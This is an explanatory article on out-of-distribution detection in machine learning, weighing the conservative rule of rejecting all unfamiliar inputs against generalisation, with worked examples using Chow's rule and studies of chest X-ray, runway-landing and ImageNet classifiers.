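# Conservative rejection of out-of-distribution inputs in reinforcement learning and high-risk classifiers

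## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution?

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution that produced the model's training data. Such inputs matter because an ordinary classifier assigns every input one of its available answers. A model that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, for example, will label an aeroplane "cat" or "dog". To prevent this, engineers can add a detector that scores how familiar each input is and makes the model withhold its answer when the score is too low. Withholding an answer is called refusal (many papers write "rejection" or "abstention"). The system then uses a fallback, which may be a person, a simpler system, or a safe stop.

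Research on refusal goes back to at least 1970, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021). *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a widely used survey, dates the name "OOD detection" to 2017. It also recommends the conservative rule for reinforcement learning agents not meant to transfer to new environments, high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, and privacy-sensitive settings. Under that rule, the model refuses every input that departs from its training data, including inputs it would have handled correctly.

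*A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) includes a test in which a network learns 10 of the 14 findings in a public collection of frontal chest X-rays. The other four, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), represent diseases missing from the training data. The benchmark also tests images unrelated to the task and images taken or prepared differently from the training images. Suppose that a classifier like this one, which for simplicity gives exactly one finding per image, receives three images: an X-ray of a familiar condition from a new scanner, an X-ray of a disease missing from its training data, and a photograph of a cat.

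The training distribution is P(X, Y), a joint probability over inputs X (here images) and labels Y (here findings). It describes how often each kind of image occurs with each finding. P(X) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and P(Y) describes how common each finding is. Engineers observe only a finite sample and infer everything they claim about these distributions from it.

The new scanner is a case of covariate shift, because its images differ in contrast or sharpness but the correct answer is still one that the model can give. Some papers, such as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), use a stricter definition, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. If the new scanner were so blurry that the same grey smudge indicated a tumour more often than before, the shift would meet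 the looser definition but not the strict one. Most of the literature on refusal uses the looser definition.

The missing disease and the cat are both examples of semantic shift, in which the input belongs to a class outside the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) says that the model then "has no hope of reaching a correct label". The paper distinguishes near from far OOD inputs, and by that measure the missing disease is near and the cat is far. Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where the prime marks the distribution that the model meets in use. Read literally, that would also cover a winter in which pneumonia is more common, but their survey makes clear that they mean new classes. New classes bring new images, so semantic shift changes P(X) as well.

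### Three definitions of what to refuse

Nobody wants a diagnosis for the cat. The disagreement is about the new scanner, and three definitions settle it in three ways.

- **Data-distribution definition.** Any input that departs from the training inputs is OOD, so the model should refuse x when x comes from some P′(X) ≠ P(X).
- **Label-distribution definition.** Only inputs from new classes are OOD, so the model should refuse x when its true label y lies outside the set of labels the model can give, y ∉ 𝒴.
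- **Model-specific definition.** The model should refuse x exactly when its own answer f(x) would be wrong, f(x) ≠ y.

Yang and colleagues set out the first two definitions, and prefer the label-distribution one for most tasks because developers usually want a model to cope with covariate shift. The model-specific definition comes from *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023). *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) had already argued for the same criterion under the name "out-of-model-scope detection".

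| Input | Data-distribution | Label-distribution | Model-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar condition, new scanner | Refuse | Answer | Refuse only if the model misreads it |
| Disease missing from training | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Photograph of a cat | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ordinary X-ray that the model misreads | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would accept the misclassified X-ray in the bottom row, because the X-ray is familiar. Guérin and colleagues point out that such an error can be catastrophic in a safety-critical system. The opposite mistake, a false refusal, occurs in the top row if the detector blocks the new scanner's image even though the classifier reads it correctly.

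Averly and Chao argue that the other two positions on covariate shift are special cases of their own. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images is the right policy for a classifier that is always correct on its training distribution and always wrong on shifted images, while accepting them all suits a classifier that never errs on a known class, whichever scanner produced the image. Real classifiers fall between these extremes, and one can measure how far each is from either.

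A drawback of the model-specific definition is that it depends on y, the correct answer, which nobody has when the classifier is in use. Researchers can check a detector's refusals against labelled data afterwards, but in use the detector has to estimate whether the model is wrong. The set of inputs to refuse also changes whenever somebody retrains the model. The data-distribution definition draws the same line for every model with the same training data, but it ignores what each model can do.

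### Scores, thresholds and measures

Guérin and colleagues stress that detectors work the same way under all three definitions, and that the choice of definition changes how researchers evaluate them. A detector computes a score g(x, f) for each input, higher for more familiar ones, and compares it with a threshold τ. If g(x, f) > τ, the model answers; otherwise it refuses. The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class.

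Developers can set τ without any OOD examples. They run the detector on ordinary inputs that they kept out of training and choose a threshold that 95% of those inputs pass, so the model rejects about 50 of every 1,000 ordinary X-rays. In Averly and Chao's variant, the 95% applies only to ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right. The 95% figure is a benchmark convention, and a hospital has no particular reason to use it.

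The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. "Positive" here means "familiar", so a false positive is an OOD input that the system accepts, such as an image of a cat that receives a diagnosis. Guérin and colleagues instead call a wrongly refused input a false positive, so readers comparing papers need to check which definition each one uses.

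AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as τ varies. The area under it equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as less familiar than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose three ordinary X-rays score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the new-scanner X-ray scores 0.7 and the cat scores 0.3. Under the data-distribution definition, the new-scanner X-ray and the cat are both OOD, which gives six pairs to compare. The detector ranks five of them correctly but puts the ordinary X-ray at 0.6 below the new-scanner X-ray at 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

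Under the label-distribution definition, the same five scores give an AUROC of 1, because the new-scanner image should now be accepted and the cat is the only input left to reject. The model-specific definition also gives 1 if the classifier reads all four X-rays correctly. The detector hasn't changed, so an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which inputs the researchers counted as OOD.

Coverage is the share of all incoming inputs that the model answers, so it depends on the mix of inputs. If a week's 1,000 images include 900 ordinary ones, of which the model answers 855, and 100 from the new scanner, of which it answers 40, coverage is 89.5%. Some of the 105 refused images will be false refusals, but the number cannot be determined from coverage alone. High coverage is not good in itself, since a model that never refuses has 100% coverage. Coverage is useful only alongside the error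 rate on the inputs that the model answered.

### Unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs

It can also make sense to reject an ordinary input. For example, an X-ray from the usual scanner might show a hazy patch that could be either of two conditions in the training data, and experienced radiologists would disagree about which. Hendrickx and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection, and distinguish it from novelty rejection, which applies when an input is too dissimilar to the training set.

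Hendrickx and colleagues trace ambiguity to two sources. Sometimes the classes overlap because the input lacks information that would distinguish them, such as a blood test in the case of the hazy patch. Sometimes the model is too simple, as when a straight line has to separate two groups whose true boundary is curved. More training data of the same kind fixes neither problem. With novelty, the model struggles because it had no examples from that region, so a few thousand images from the new scanner might well fix it. Besides new equipment, they list broken sensors, gradual drift in the data and inputs designed to fool the model as causes of novelty.

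A classifier's confidence doesn't reliably show whether an input is familiar. The hazy X-ray is familiar, but the classifier has low confidence in its prediction. It may classify the cat with high confidence because it was trained only to tell lung conditions apart, and some pattern in the fur may resemble one of them. Li and colleagues distinguish *label uncertainty*, uncertainty about which known class is correct, from *OOD uncertainty*, uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all. They argue that detectors based on the classifier's uncertainty measure label uncertainty, which is then reported as OOD uncertainty.

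This affects how one builds the system. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a detector placed in front of the classifier, with access only to the input, can typically perform only novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection needs a detector that has access to the classifier's output or is part of the same model. The conservative rule requires only novelty rejection, while the model-specific definition requires both because it covers wrong answers whatever their cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a more recent survey, gives the fields separate names. It uses "selective classification" for abstaining on uncertain inputs within the training distribution and "OOD detection" for the rest.

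### How different is a different distribution?

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object that "a different distribution" is not a clear idea and criticise its use as a standard definition of OOD. They warn that the loose usage may lead researchers to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have made progress only on a limited kind. They instead distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. On a natural reading of these labels, the new scanner gives a transformed or related distribution, while the cat comes from the complement, which contains what the training distribution leaves out.

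It can be hard to decide whether an input is out of distribution, partly because a distribution describes a population, while a detector receives one image at a time. An old scanner and a new one could each have produced the same picture. Shift also comes in degrees. Guérin and colleagues took a classifier for small everyday images (ten classes such as cat, truck and ship) and brightened its test pictures step by step. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. At factor two the classifier still gets four in five pictures right, and the definition sets no threshold for calling them out of distribution. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to the Sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap, and built a benchmark that sorts test images by degree of shift.

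Even new classes have borderline cases. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) asks whether a dog of an unseen breed is OOD for a model whose training data contain the class "dog". Similarly, whether an unusual form of a familiar lung disease counts as a new class depends on how finely the labels divide diseases.

When inputs have many dimensions, probability density is a poor guide to what a sample looks like. This is a problem for *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark paper that ties being OOD to having an extremely low density under the training distribution. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains the problem with the Gaussian distribution, whose density is highest at the centre. In 10,000 dimensions, the number of pixels in a 100-by-100 greyscale image, almost all samples from a standard Gaussian lie in a thin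 shell about 100 units from the centre. If the training set were drawn from this distribution, a point at the centre would have the highest density but resemble nothing in the set.

Guérin and colleagues argue that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in distribution, because even fresh test images from the same source fall outside the training set's convex hull, meaning that no weighted average of training images reproduces them. They consider fixing this by calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This definition is unambiguous, but it applies only to sets, so a detector can't use it to decide what to do with a single X-ray.

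The vagueness is most serious for the data-distribution definition. Yang and colleagues describe the conservative model as one that answers only inputs "exactly from the training distribution", which on the strictest reading would exclude any new patient. In practice, whoever picks the score and the threshold decides how much difference is too much. Farquhar and Gal offer researchers a template for stating which shifts their work covers. A hospital could similarly list which scanners, views and patient ages count as familiar before setting the threshold τ.

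## Why would a model refuse every input that departs from its training data?

A hospital must decide what its classifier should do with an image from outside its list of familiar scanners and patients, however it draws up that list. Yang and colleagues prefer the label-distribution definition for most tasks, but they allow for the stricter one by describing OOD detection more broadly, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They credit this description to a 2019 paper by Pleiss and colleagues.

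A classifier may refuse an image because it cannot classify it correctly, as with a disease missing from its training data, or because whoever deploys it would rather it not try, as with images from a new scanner. That preference can be sensible even if the classifier would have read most of the new scanner's images correctly.

Yang and colleagues recommend the conservative rule for non-transferable reinforcement learning agents (such as game-playing programs that learn by trial and error from rewards), high-risk tasks and privacy-sensitive settings in only two sentences, with four citations. They offer no experiment and no estimate of what would be lost by refusing. The words "non-transferable" and "high-risk" at least hint at a reason, but Yang and colleagues don't say what harm a refusal would prevent in privacy-sensitive settings. Just before this passage they call the detection of covariate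 shift controversial, so the survey shows little more than that researchers consider the rule respectable in these settings.

Rejecting inputs for their appearance has a parallel in sensory anomaly detection, which the same survey covers. There, the task itself is to detect changes in appearance, for example to spot faulty parts on an assembly line or forged paintings. The conservative rule adds this kind of detector to a model built for a different task.

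### The case for refusing

Suppose the X-ray classifier correctly reads 99% of 5,000 held-out images, all from the hospital's usual scanner. This is good evidence that it will read similar images accurately, but it is hardly any evidence of whether it will do well or badly on images from the new scanner.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a neural network that locates runways for landing aircraft. They argue that test data alone can't readily distinguish a model that has learned a general mechanism from one that relies on a coincidence in the training images. A classifier that has learned to recognise pneumonia could get the same test score as one that has learned to recognise the portable scanner used for the sickest patients, until the hospital replaces that scanner.

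Before a dangerous system goes into use, safety engineers write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) stress that every claim in a safety case depends on the operating conditions it assumes. If those conditions change, the claims may still be true, but the safety case no longer supports them.

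Errors under new conditions are also hard to notice. A classifier that misreads an image from the new scanner returns a finding in the usual format, possibly with high confidence, so only someone who knows the correct answer can spot the mistake. In a hospital, the correct answer may come months later from a biopsy, or never if the finding was "healthy" and nobody ordered one. Labelled examples are also scarce before deployment. Hodge and colleagues point out that collecting OOD examples can be expensive and sometimes dangerous, because the scenarios engineers most want to test include serious accidents.

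A false refusal takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time, whereas a false "healthy" can leave a tumour undetected during the months when it was treatable. For safety-critical uses, Hodge and colleagues therefore care more about a low rate of OOD inputs accepted as familiar than about a high AUROC.

According to Yang and colleagues, research on detecting covariate shift often starts from the claim that such shift usually causes a significant drop in performance. That may be true, although models get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong, as the next section describes. But a smaller drop can also justify refusal, depending on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

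### Chow's rule

The usual way to weigh these costs is Chow's rule, which takes its name from the author of a 1970 paper on refusal. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost c_e and a refusal cost c_r. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's answer to input x is wrong. Answering then costs p(x) · c_e on average, and refusing costs c_r whatever the model would have answered. The cheaper choice is to refuse when

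p(x) · c_e > c_r, or equivalently p(x) > c_r / c_e.

If misreading an X-ray is 50 times as bad as sending it to a radiologist, the classifier should refuse any image with more than a 1/50, or 2%, chance of error. An image with a 3% chance of error therefore goes to the radiologist, even though the classifier would read 97 in 100 such images correctly. If an error is only five times as bad as a refusal, the threshold is 20% and the classifier reads that image itself. If the two are equally bad, refusing is never better than answering.

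Familiarity doesn't appear in this formula. Chow's rule is in effect the model-specific definition with costs attached, and it treats a hazy X-ray from the old scanner the same as a clear one from the new scanner if both carry the same chance of error. Familiarity matters because the hospital has to estimate p(x). For ordinary images, it can count how often the classifier was wrong on the test set at a given level of confidence. It has no such record for the new scanner, so p(x) could be 1% or 60%.

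The conservative rule amounts to assuming that p(x) is above c_r / c_e wherever there is no evidence. In its most pessimistic form, it assumes that p(x) = 1. This is the same as comparing the worst outcome of each option, which decision theorists call the minimax criterion. The worst outcome has a loss of c_e if the model answers and c_r if it refuses, so under this criterion the model should refuse whenever an error is worse than a refusal.

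A hospital with a 2% error threshold can justify the conservative rule with a much less pessimistic assumption. Its classifier misreads 1% of ordinary images, so refusing every image from the new scanner is better than answering them all if the new scanner more than doubles the error rate. With a 20% threshold, the error rate would have to rise more than twentyfold. The conservative rule therefore needs a weaker assumption when the stakes are higher, which is presumably why people use it in medicine and not in photo sorting.

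The assumption may also stop being justified once the new inputs have been tested. Suppose radiologists label a random sample of n images from the new scanner and the classifier gets every one right. If its true error rate there were 2% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.98ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 149. After 149 correct readings, the expected harm from errors no longer easily justifies refusing every image from the new scanner. (One misread image would raise the required number to 236.) This test only works for changes the hospital knows about, such as a newly bought scanner, so it can't cover an unnoticed fault in the detector plate.

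The cost of refusing, c_r, can be misjudged just as p(x) can, because the fallback also makes mistakes. If the fallback errs with probability q and its time costs c_h, then c_r = c_h + q · c_e, and the condition for refusing becomes p(x) > q + c_h / c_e. If a radiologist misreads 5% of the new scanner's images and their time costs a fiftieth as much as an error, the threshold rises from 2% to 7%. Anyone who adopts the conservative rule is assuming that the fallback handles unfamiliar inputs better than the model does. That is usually a reasonable assumption for a radiologist with time to look twice, but less so for a pilot who gets the controls back ten seconds before touchdown.

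The rarity of unfamiliar inputs also matters, though it isn't in the formula either. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a hospital can assume a cautious value for p(x), because even if that value is wrong, it will waste very little time. But if a third of its images come from the new scanner, the hospital needs to estimate p(x) rather than assume it.

### The operational design domain

Engineers already restrict machines to conditions they have examined. An operational design domain is the set of conditions a system is designed for, such as daylight driving on motorways below a certain speed. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the concept to automated driving. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since adapted it for components that use machine learning.

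People write down a design domain, whereas a training distribution is whatever the data happen to contain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. The model may also fail to learn a particular sign because its developers chose training settings that maximised the overall score. Checking the design domain would catch only the Chinese sign. Comparing inputs with the training data might also catch the rare European sign, so the conservative rule is stricter. Neither check would catch the sign that the model failed to learn because of its training settings.

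EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA states that the paper is not yet definitive guidance. As Valentin and colleagues summarise it, the guidance is to monitor the input, the output, and the model's internal representation of the situation while a system is running. Checking inputs against a design domain is closest to the conservative rule, but EASA does not rely on it alone. In November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the consultation period is three months and a second proposal is planned for 2026.

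The difficult step is turning a written domain into a rule about pixels. EASA's framework offers only limited guidance on this, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Dario and colleagues ran into the problem when they checked 12,212 public synthetic training images of runway approaches against a published design domain for the same task. Only about 64% fell inside the domain, and they removed the rest before training a network to find the runway.

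They then compared monitors on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of these images. Their OOD monitor ignores the network and rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training set. A model-specific monitor instead looks for unusual values inside the network. They also repeated the test on artificially corrupted versions of the images, including ones with fog and random pixel noise.

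The two middle columns of the table show Dario and colleagues' results as shares of all images. The last column is the errors caught divided by total rejections. This ratio is the figure to compare with Chow's threshold.

| Images | Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Uncorrupted | Model-specific | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
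| Heaviest fog | OOD | 28.1% | 66.6% | 30% |
| Heaviest fog | Model-specific | 8.0% | 9.0% | 47% |
| Heaviest noise | OOD | 81.6% | 18.4% | 82% |
| Heaviest noise | Model-specific | 4.7% | 8.5% | 36% |

On uncorrupted images, the OOD monitor did little better than random rejection, since the network misclassified 21% of the images the monitor rejected and 20.2% of all images. Under heavy noise, the monitor did far better. It rejected every image, and the network would have misclassified most of them. The model-specific monitor let through nearly all of these errors, and Dario and colleagues think this is because it depends on the same internal signals that the noise disturbs. This favours the conservative rule, because a check that doesn't use those signals can't fail when they are disturbed.

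The fog result is harder to judge because the OOD monitor rejected about 95% of the foggy images, but the network's output was correct for seven in ten of those. By Chow's rule, rejecting them is still better than accepting them if an error is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a refusal, which seems likely when an aircraft is landing. Dario and colleagues call this a "precautionary principle" and accept the high rejection rate because they consider such corruptions rare. But they also conclude that systems with these monitors are still unavailable too often for safety-critical use. Their OOD monitor is deliberately simple, so a better one might reject fewer images that the network gets right.

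### The case for generalising

People train models to use them on new inputs, so it would be odd for a model to refuse an input just because it looks a little different from the training data. Yang and colleagues describe a neighbouring field, domain generalisation, where researchers expect covariate shift and judge a model by how accurate it remains. They would want the model to classify data from a new scanner correctly, whereas the conservative rule counts rejecting that data as a success.

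In their discussion of future work, Yang and colleagues mostly favour generalisation. They want a classifier that is robust to covariate shift and still notices new classes, and they complain that researchers have pursued the two goals separately. Full-spectrum OOD detection combines them by treating images of known classes as in-distribution even after covariate shift. Researchers working on it found that most earlier detectors react more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In the hospital, one of those earlier detectors might reject an image of pneumonia from the new scanner and accept an image of an unknown disease from the old one. A defender of the conservative rule would welcome the rejection, but even they should object to accepting the unknown disease.

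Yang and colleagues regard the reason for rejecting new classes as obvious, but they ask anyone who wants to detect changes in appearance to specify a scenario in which this is necessary. At best, their own two sentences on the conservative rule only begin to meet that standard, because "high-risk" describes how harmful errors would be without establishing whether the model makes them.

The conservative rule applies however well the model can handle an input, so it discards more correct answers as models improve. Suppose the hospital finds a better way to train on the same images, and the new classifier reads the new scanner's output perfectly. Under the rule, the classifier must still refuse all of that output, so the hospital gets no benefit from the improvement.

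Hodge and colleagues favour OOD detection in safety cases, but they criticise authors who equate "out of distribution" with "unsafe", since autonomous systems can handle unknown scenarios safely. They warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make its operators distrust it, and that confining a system to its design domain prevents it from generalising to new ones. They borrow an example from McAllister and colleagues, in which a ground robot learns to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, a typical neural network becomes highly uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to avoiding collisions. A detector that considers every feature of the input will be too pessimistic in the same way.

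The obvious remedy is a detector that looks only at features relevant to the task. Valentin and colleagues tried something similar with their runway network. They broke its internal representation into 512 features and called features "contentful" if they were active at similar rates across four sources of images, one a flight simulator and the others based on satellite imagery. They called the rest "stylistic", and these tracked things like colour and texture. A monitor that checked for 34 features, most of them contentful, distinguished images with a runway from images without one with an AUROC of 0.96. This was an easy test, because the researchers made the negative examples by cropping out the runway. It doesn't show that the monitor would detect when the network is about to mislocate a visible runway.

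Much of the disagreement depends on whether the shift is foreseeable. When a hospital orders a new scanner, it can collect images, test the classifier and retrain it if necessary, so permanent refusal would just avoid that work. When nobody foresaw the shift, an advocate of generalisation can offer little beyond the hope that the model will still work, and Chow's rule with a pessimistic p(x) is a reasonable stopgap. Hodge and colleagues describe how to keep the refusals temporary. Engineers examine the novel cases that the detector has flagged, add them to the training data where appropriate, and redefine the design domain. They must also update the safety case with new evidence each time they extend what the model may answer.

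## Are unfamiliar inputs the ones a model gets wrong?

The conservative rule uses familiarity as a substitute for correctness because a detector can estimate familiarity while the model is in use, when the correct answers aren't available. Guérin and colleagues attribute this substitution to a belief that a network learns exactly the information in its training data. If that were true, the X-ray classifier would read every image from the old scanner correctly and every image from the new one incorrectly. Real classifiers get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right, so familiarity and correctness combine into four cases.

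| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | Correct answer | Missed error |
| **Unfamiliar input** | False refusal | Error avoided |

The conservative rule goes wrong by missing errors (the top-right cell) and by refusing inputs the model would get right (the bottom-left cell). Missed errors make the system less safe, and false refusals make it less available, meaning less ready to do its job. The bottom-left cell is empty for new classes because the model has no correct answer to give, so false refusals come only from covariate shift. Missed errors can occur even on the training images. A ResNet-34 network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassifies 127 of its 50,000 training images.

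### What a perfect detector would miss

To measure how often the two bad cells occur, Guérin and colleagues used three collections of small images, two of everyday objects and animals and one of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. They tested each of the 27 pairings on two network architectures, for a total of 54 tests.

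They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each image to refuse every OOD image and accept every ordinary test image. No real detector is this good, but using a perfect one means that any remaining mistakes come from the rule and not from poor detection.

Recall is the share of the network's errors that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejections that would have been errors. For new classes, precision is always 1, but the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for covariate shift and attacks. Precision was also lower, because the detector rejected many correct answers.

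The earlier brightness example shows how this happens. It uses one of the experiment's shifts, a brightness factor of three. With 1,000 images of each kind, the network makes 63 errors on the originals and 448 on the bright images. A perfect OOD detector refuses all the bright images and none of the originals, so it catches 448 of the 511 errors, a recall of 0.88. But the network would have classified 552 of the 1,000 refused images correctly, so the detector's precision is only 0.45.

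Recall also depends on the number of unfamiliar inputs, and benchmarks contain far more of them than most deployed systems would receive. Suppose that one image in 100 belongs to a new class and the classifier misclassifies 5% of the rest. In 10,000 images, it makes 100 errors on new classes and 495 on familiar ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 17% of the errors. The conservative rule may still be useful for those 100 images, but it can't be the main protection against mistakes.

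Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the ranking changed when they scored for catching errors instead of OOD images. One detector, Outside-the-Box, rejects an input if the network's internal values fall outside the ranges recorded on training data. It had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. Its recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77 when they computed those ranges without the misclassified training images, while its precision stayed at 0.68.

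### When refusing unfamiliar inputs pays

Whether the lost answers matter depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. Refusing a whole group of images is worthwhile under Chow's rule when an error is more than 1/p times as bad as a refusal, where p is the group's error rate. The table applies this rule to the brightness example.

| Brightness factor | Errors avoided per 1,000 refusals | Correct answers discarded | Error-to-refusal cost ratio above which refusing pays |
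|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 63 | 937 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 196 | 804 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 448 | 552 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 621 | 379 | 1.6 |

Suppose a hospital or a factory treats factor two as unfamiliar. If an error is three times as bad as a refusal, the network should answer both the originals and the brightened images. If it is ten times as bad, the network should answer the originals and refuse the brightened images, as the conservative rule recommends. If it is 50 times as bad, as in the earlier X-ray example, the network should refuse the originals too, which means nobody should use it without some way of picking out its errors.

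At factor two, the conservative rule is the best blanket policy only when a wrong answer is between 5.1 and 15.9 times as bad as a rejection. A more severe shift lowers the bottom of that range, and a more accurate network raises the top. With a 1% error rate on familiar images, the top would be 100. High stakes are a weaker argument for the rule than they seem, because they also count against answering familiar inputs. The rule suits a model that is very accurate on familiar inputs and much worse, or untested, on unfamiliar ones.

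These policies treat all 1,000 images at one brightness the same way. The model-specific definition is attractive because a good enough monitor could separate the 196 errors from the 804 correct answers.

### The same images and different classifiers

Averly and Chao show how much the answer depends on the model. They tested classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on four other sets of images from the same classes. One set has newer photographs collected in a similar way, another has sketches, a third has images in various other styles, and the fourth has photographs chosen because classifiers had confidently misclassified them. The table gives the accuracy of three models. ResNet50 is a conventional network trained on ImageNet, while the CLIP models were trained on a much more diverse set of images.

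| Classifier | Newer photographs | Sketches | Other styles | Hard photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.4% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 59.5% | 35.5% | 60.6% | 22.8% |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 75.8% | 59.6% | 87.7% | 70.7% |

Refusing every sketch would discard about a quarter of ResNet50's answers as false refusals, but about three-fifths of those from the largest CLIP model.

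Averly and Chao identify two special cases. G-ODIN, the framework that refuses all covariate-shifted images, would fit only if every entry were 0%, and SEM, which accepts them all, only if every entry were 100%. Only ResNet50's score on the hard photographs matches either extreme, largely because of how people chose those photographs. A third framework, SCOD, refuses new classes and misclassified familiar images but does not cover covariate shift.

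A defender of the conservative rule could fairly object that sketches may be familiar to CLIP. Averly and Chao attribute most of its robustness to its diverse training data. If that data included plenty of sketches, the data-distribution definition would let CLIP answer them too, and the table would partly reflect CLIP's familiarity with more kinds of images. But the rule would then be hard to apply to any model whose training data nobody can inspect.

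Averly and Chao also tested five detectors on the model-specific task. The simplest score, the classifier's highest class probability, was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, on both ordinary and covariate-shifted images. Right and wrong answers tended to be easier to separate for classifiers that were more accurate on the shifted images, so work on generalisation helps with refusal as well. Correctly classified shifted images were difficult to distinguish from misclassified ordinary ones.

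But even the best score left many errors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, it accepted 65.7% of the sketches for ResNet50. That model classifies only 24.1% of all the sketches correctly, so at least 41.6% were accepted and misclassified. For the largest CLIP model, at least 27.8% were. A working conservative detector would have prevented all these errors, but it would also have rejected the correct answers in the table.

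### Evidence from newer models and monitors

Both papers tested classifiers that are now several years old, but the best scores for spotting errors still differ from the best scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared scores on convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, and on vision transformers, a newer design. Simple probability scores were again the best at catching misclassifications in both. Other scores were better at detecting OOD inputs, and which was best depended on the network and, for convolutional networks, on the severity of the shift.

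An obvious response is to use two scores, one for each purpose. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that this gives substantially more reliable classifiers than a single score. The OOD-based methods helped noticeably only when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, and the benefit was marginal for near-OOD inputs, such as an unknown lung disease that resembles a known one.

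The April 2026 runway study by Dario and colleagues also suggests that the two kinds of monitor catch different errors. On uncorrupted images, each caught errors on about 4% of all images and together they caught errors on 7.1%, so they overlapped on only about one image in 100. Dario and colleagues then added a third monitor, which checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the design domain. The three together rejected about 41% of the images and caught just under half the errors.

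On uncorrupted images, the network was wrong on 20.2% of all images and on 17.7% of those that passed all three monitors. The model-specific monitor alone would have lowered the error rate to 18.1% while rejecting only 11% of the images. The extra rejections from the other two monitors therefore lowered it by only another 0.4 percentage points.

Both kinds of monitor can also fail on the same images. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network made errors on 38.6% of images, and the two monitors together caught fewer than a third of these errors. Evidently, a blur can cause errors without pushing the few image properties that the OOD monitor checks outside their usual range.

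Guérin and colleagues present the model-specific definition as unambiguous, and for a classifier it is, because the label is either right or wrong. For a network that locates runways, someone has to choose how large an error counts as wrong. Dario and colleagues required the predicted and true boxes to share at least 70% of the area they cover together, although 50% is a more common threshold. In the other landing study, from May 2026, Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. Their best network has a median error of 1.9 pixels, so a strict two-pixel limit would put almost half of its outputs out of scope.

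Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, to mean that the network's internal representation of an input lacks the features its predictions rely on, whether or not the prediction is wrong. The advantage is that a monitor can check this without the correct answer. Their monitor is also conservative, rejecting inputs by default based on features instead of pixels. When none of the selected features is active, it puts the chance that the input is in scope at no more than 50%, and each active feature can only raise that estimate.

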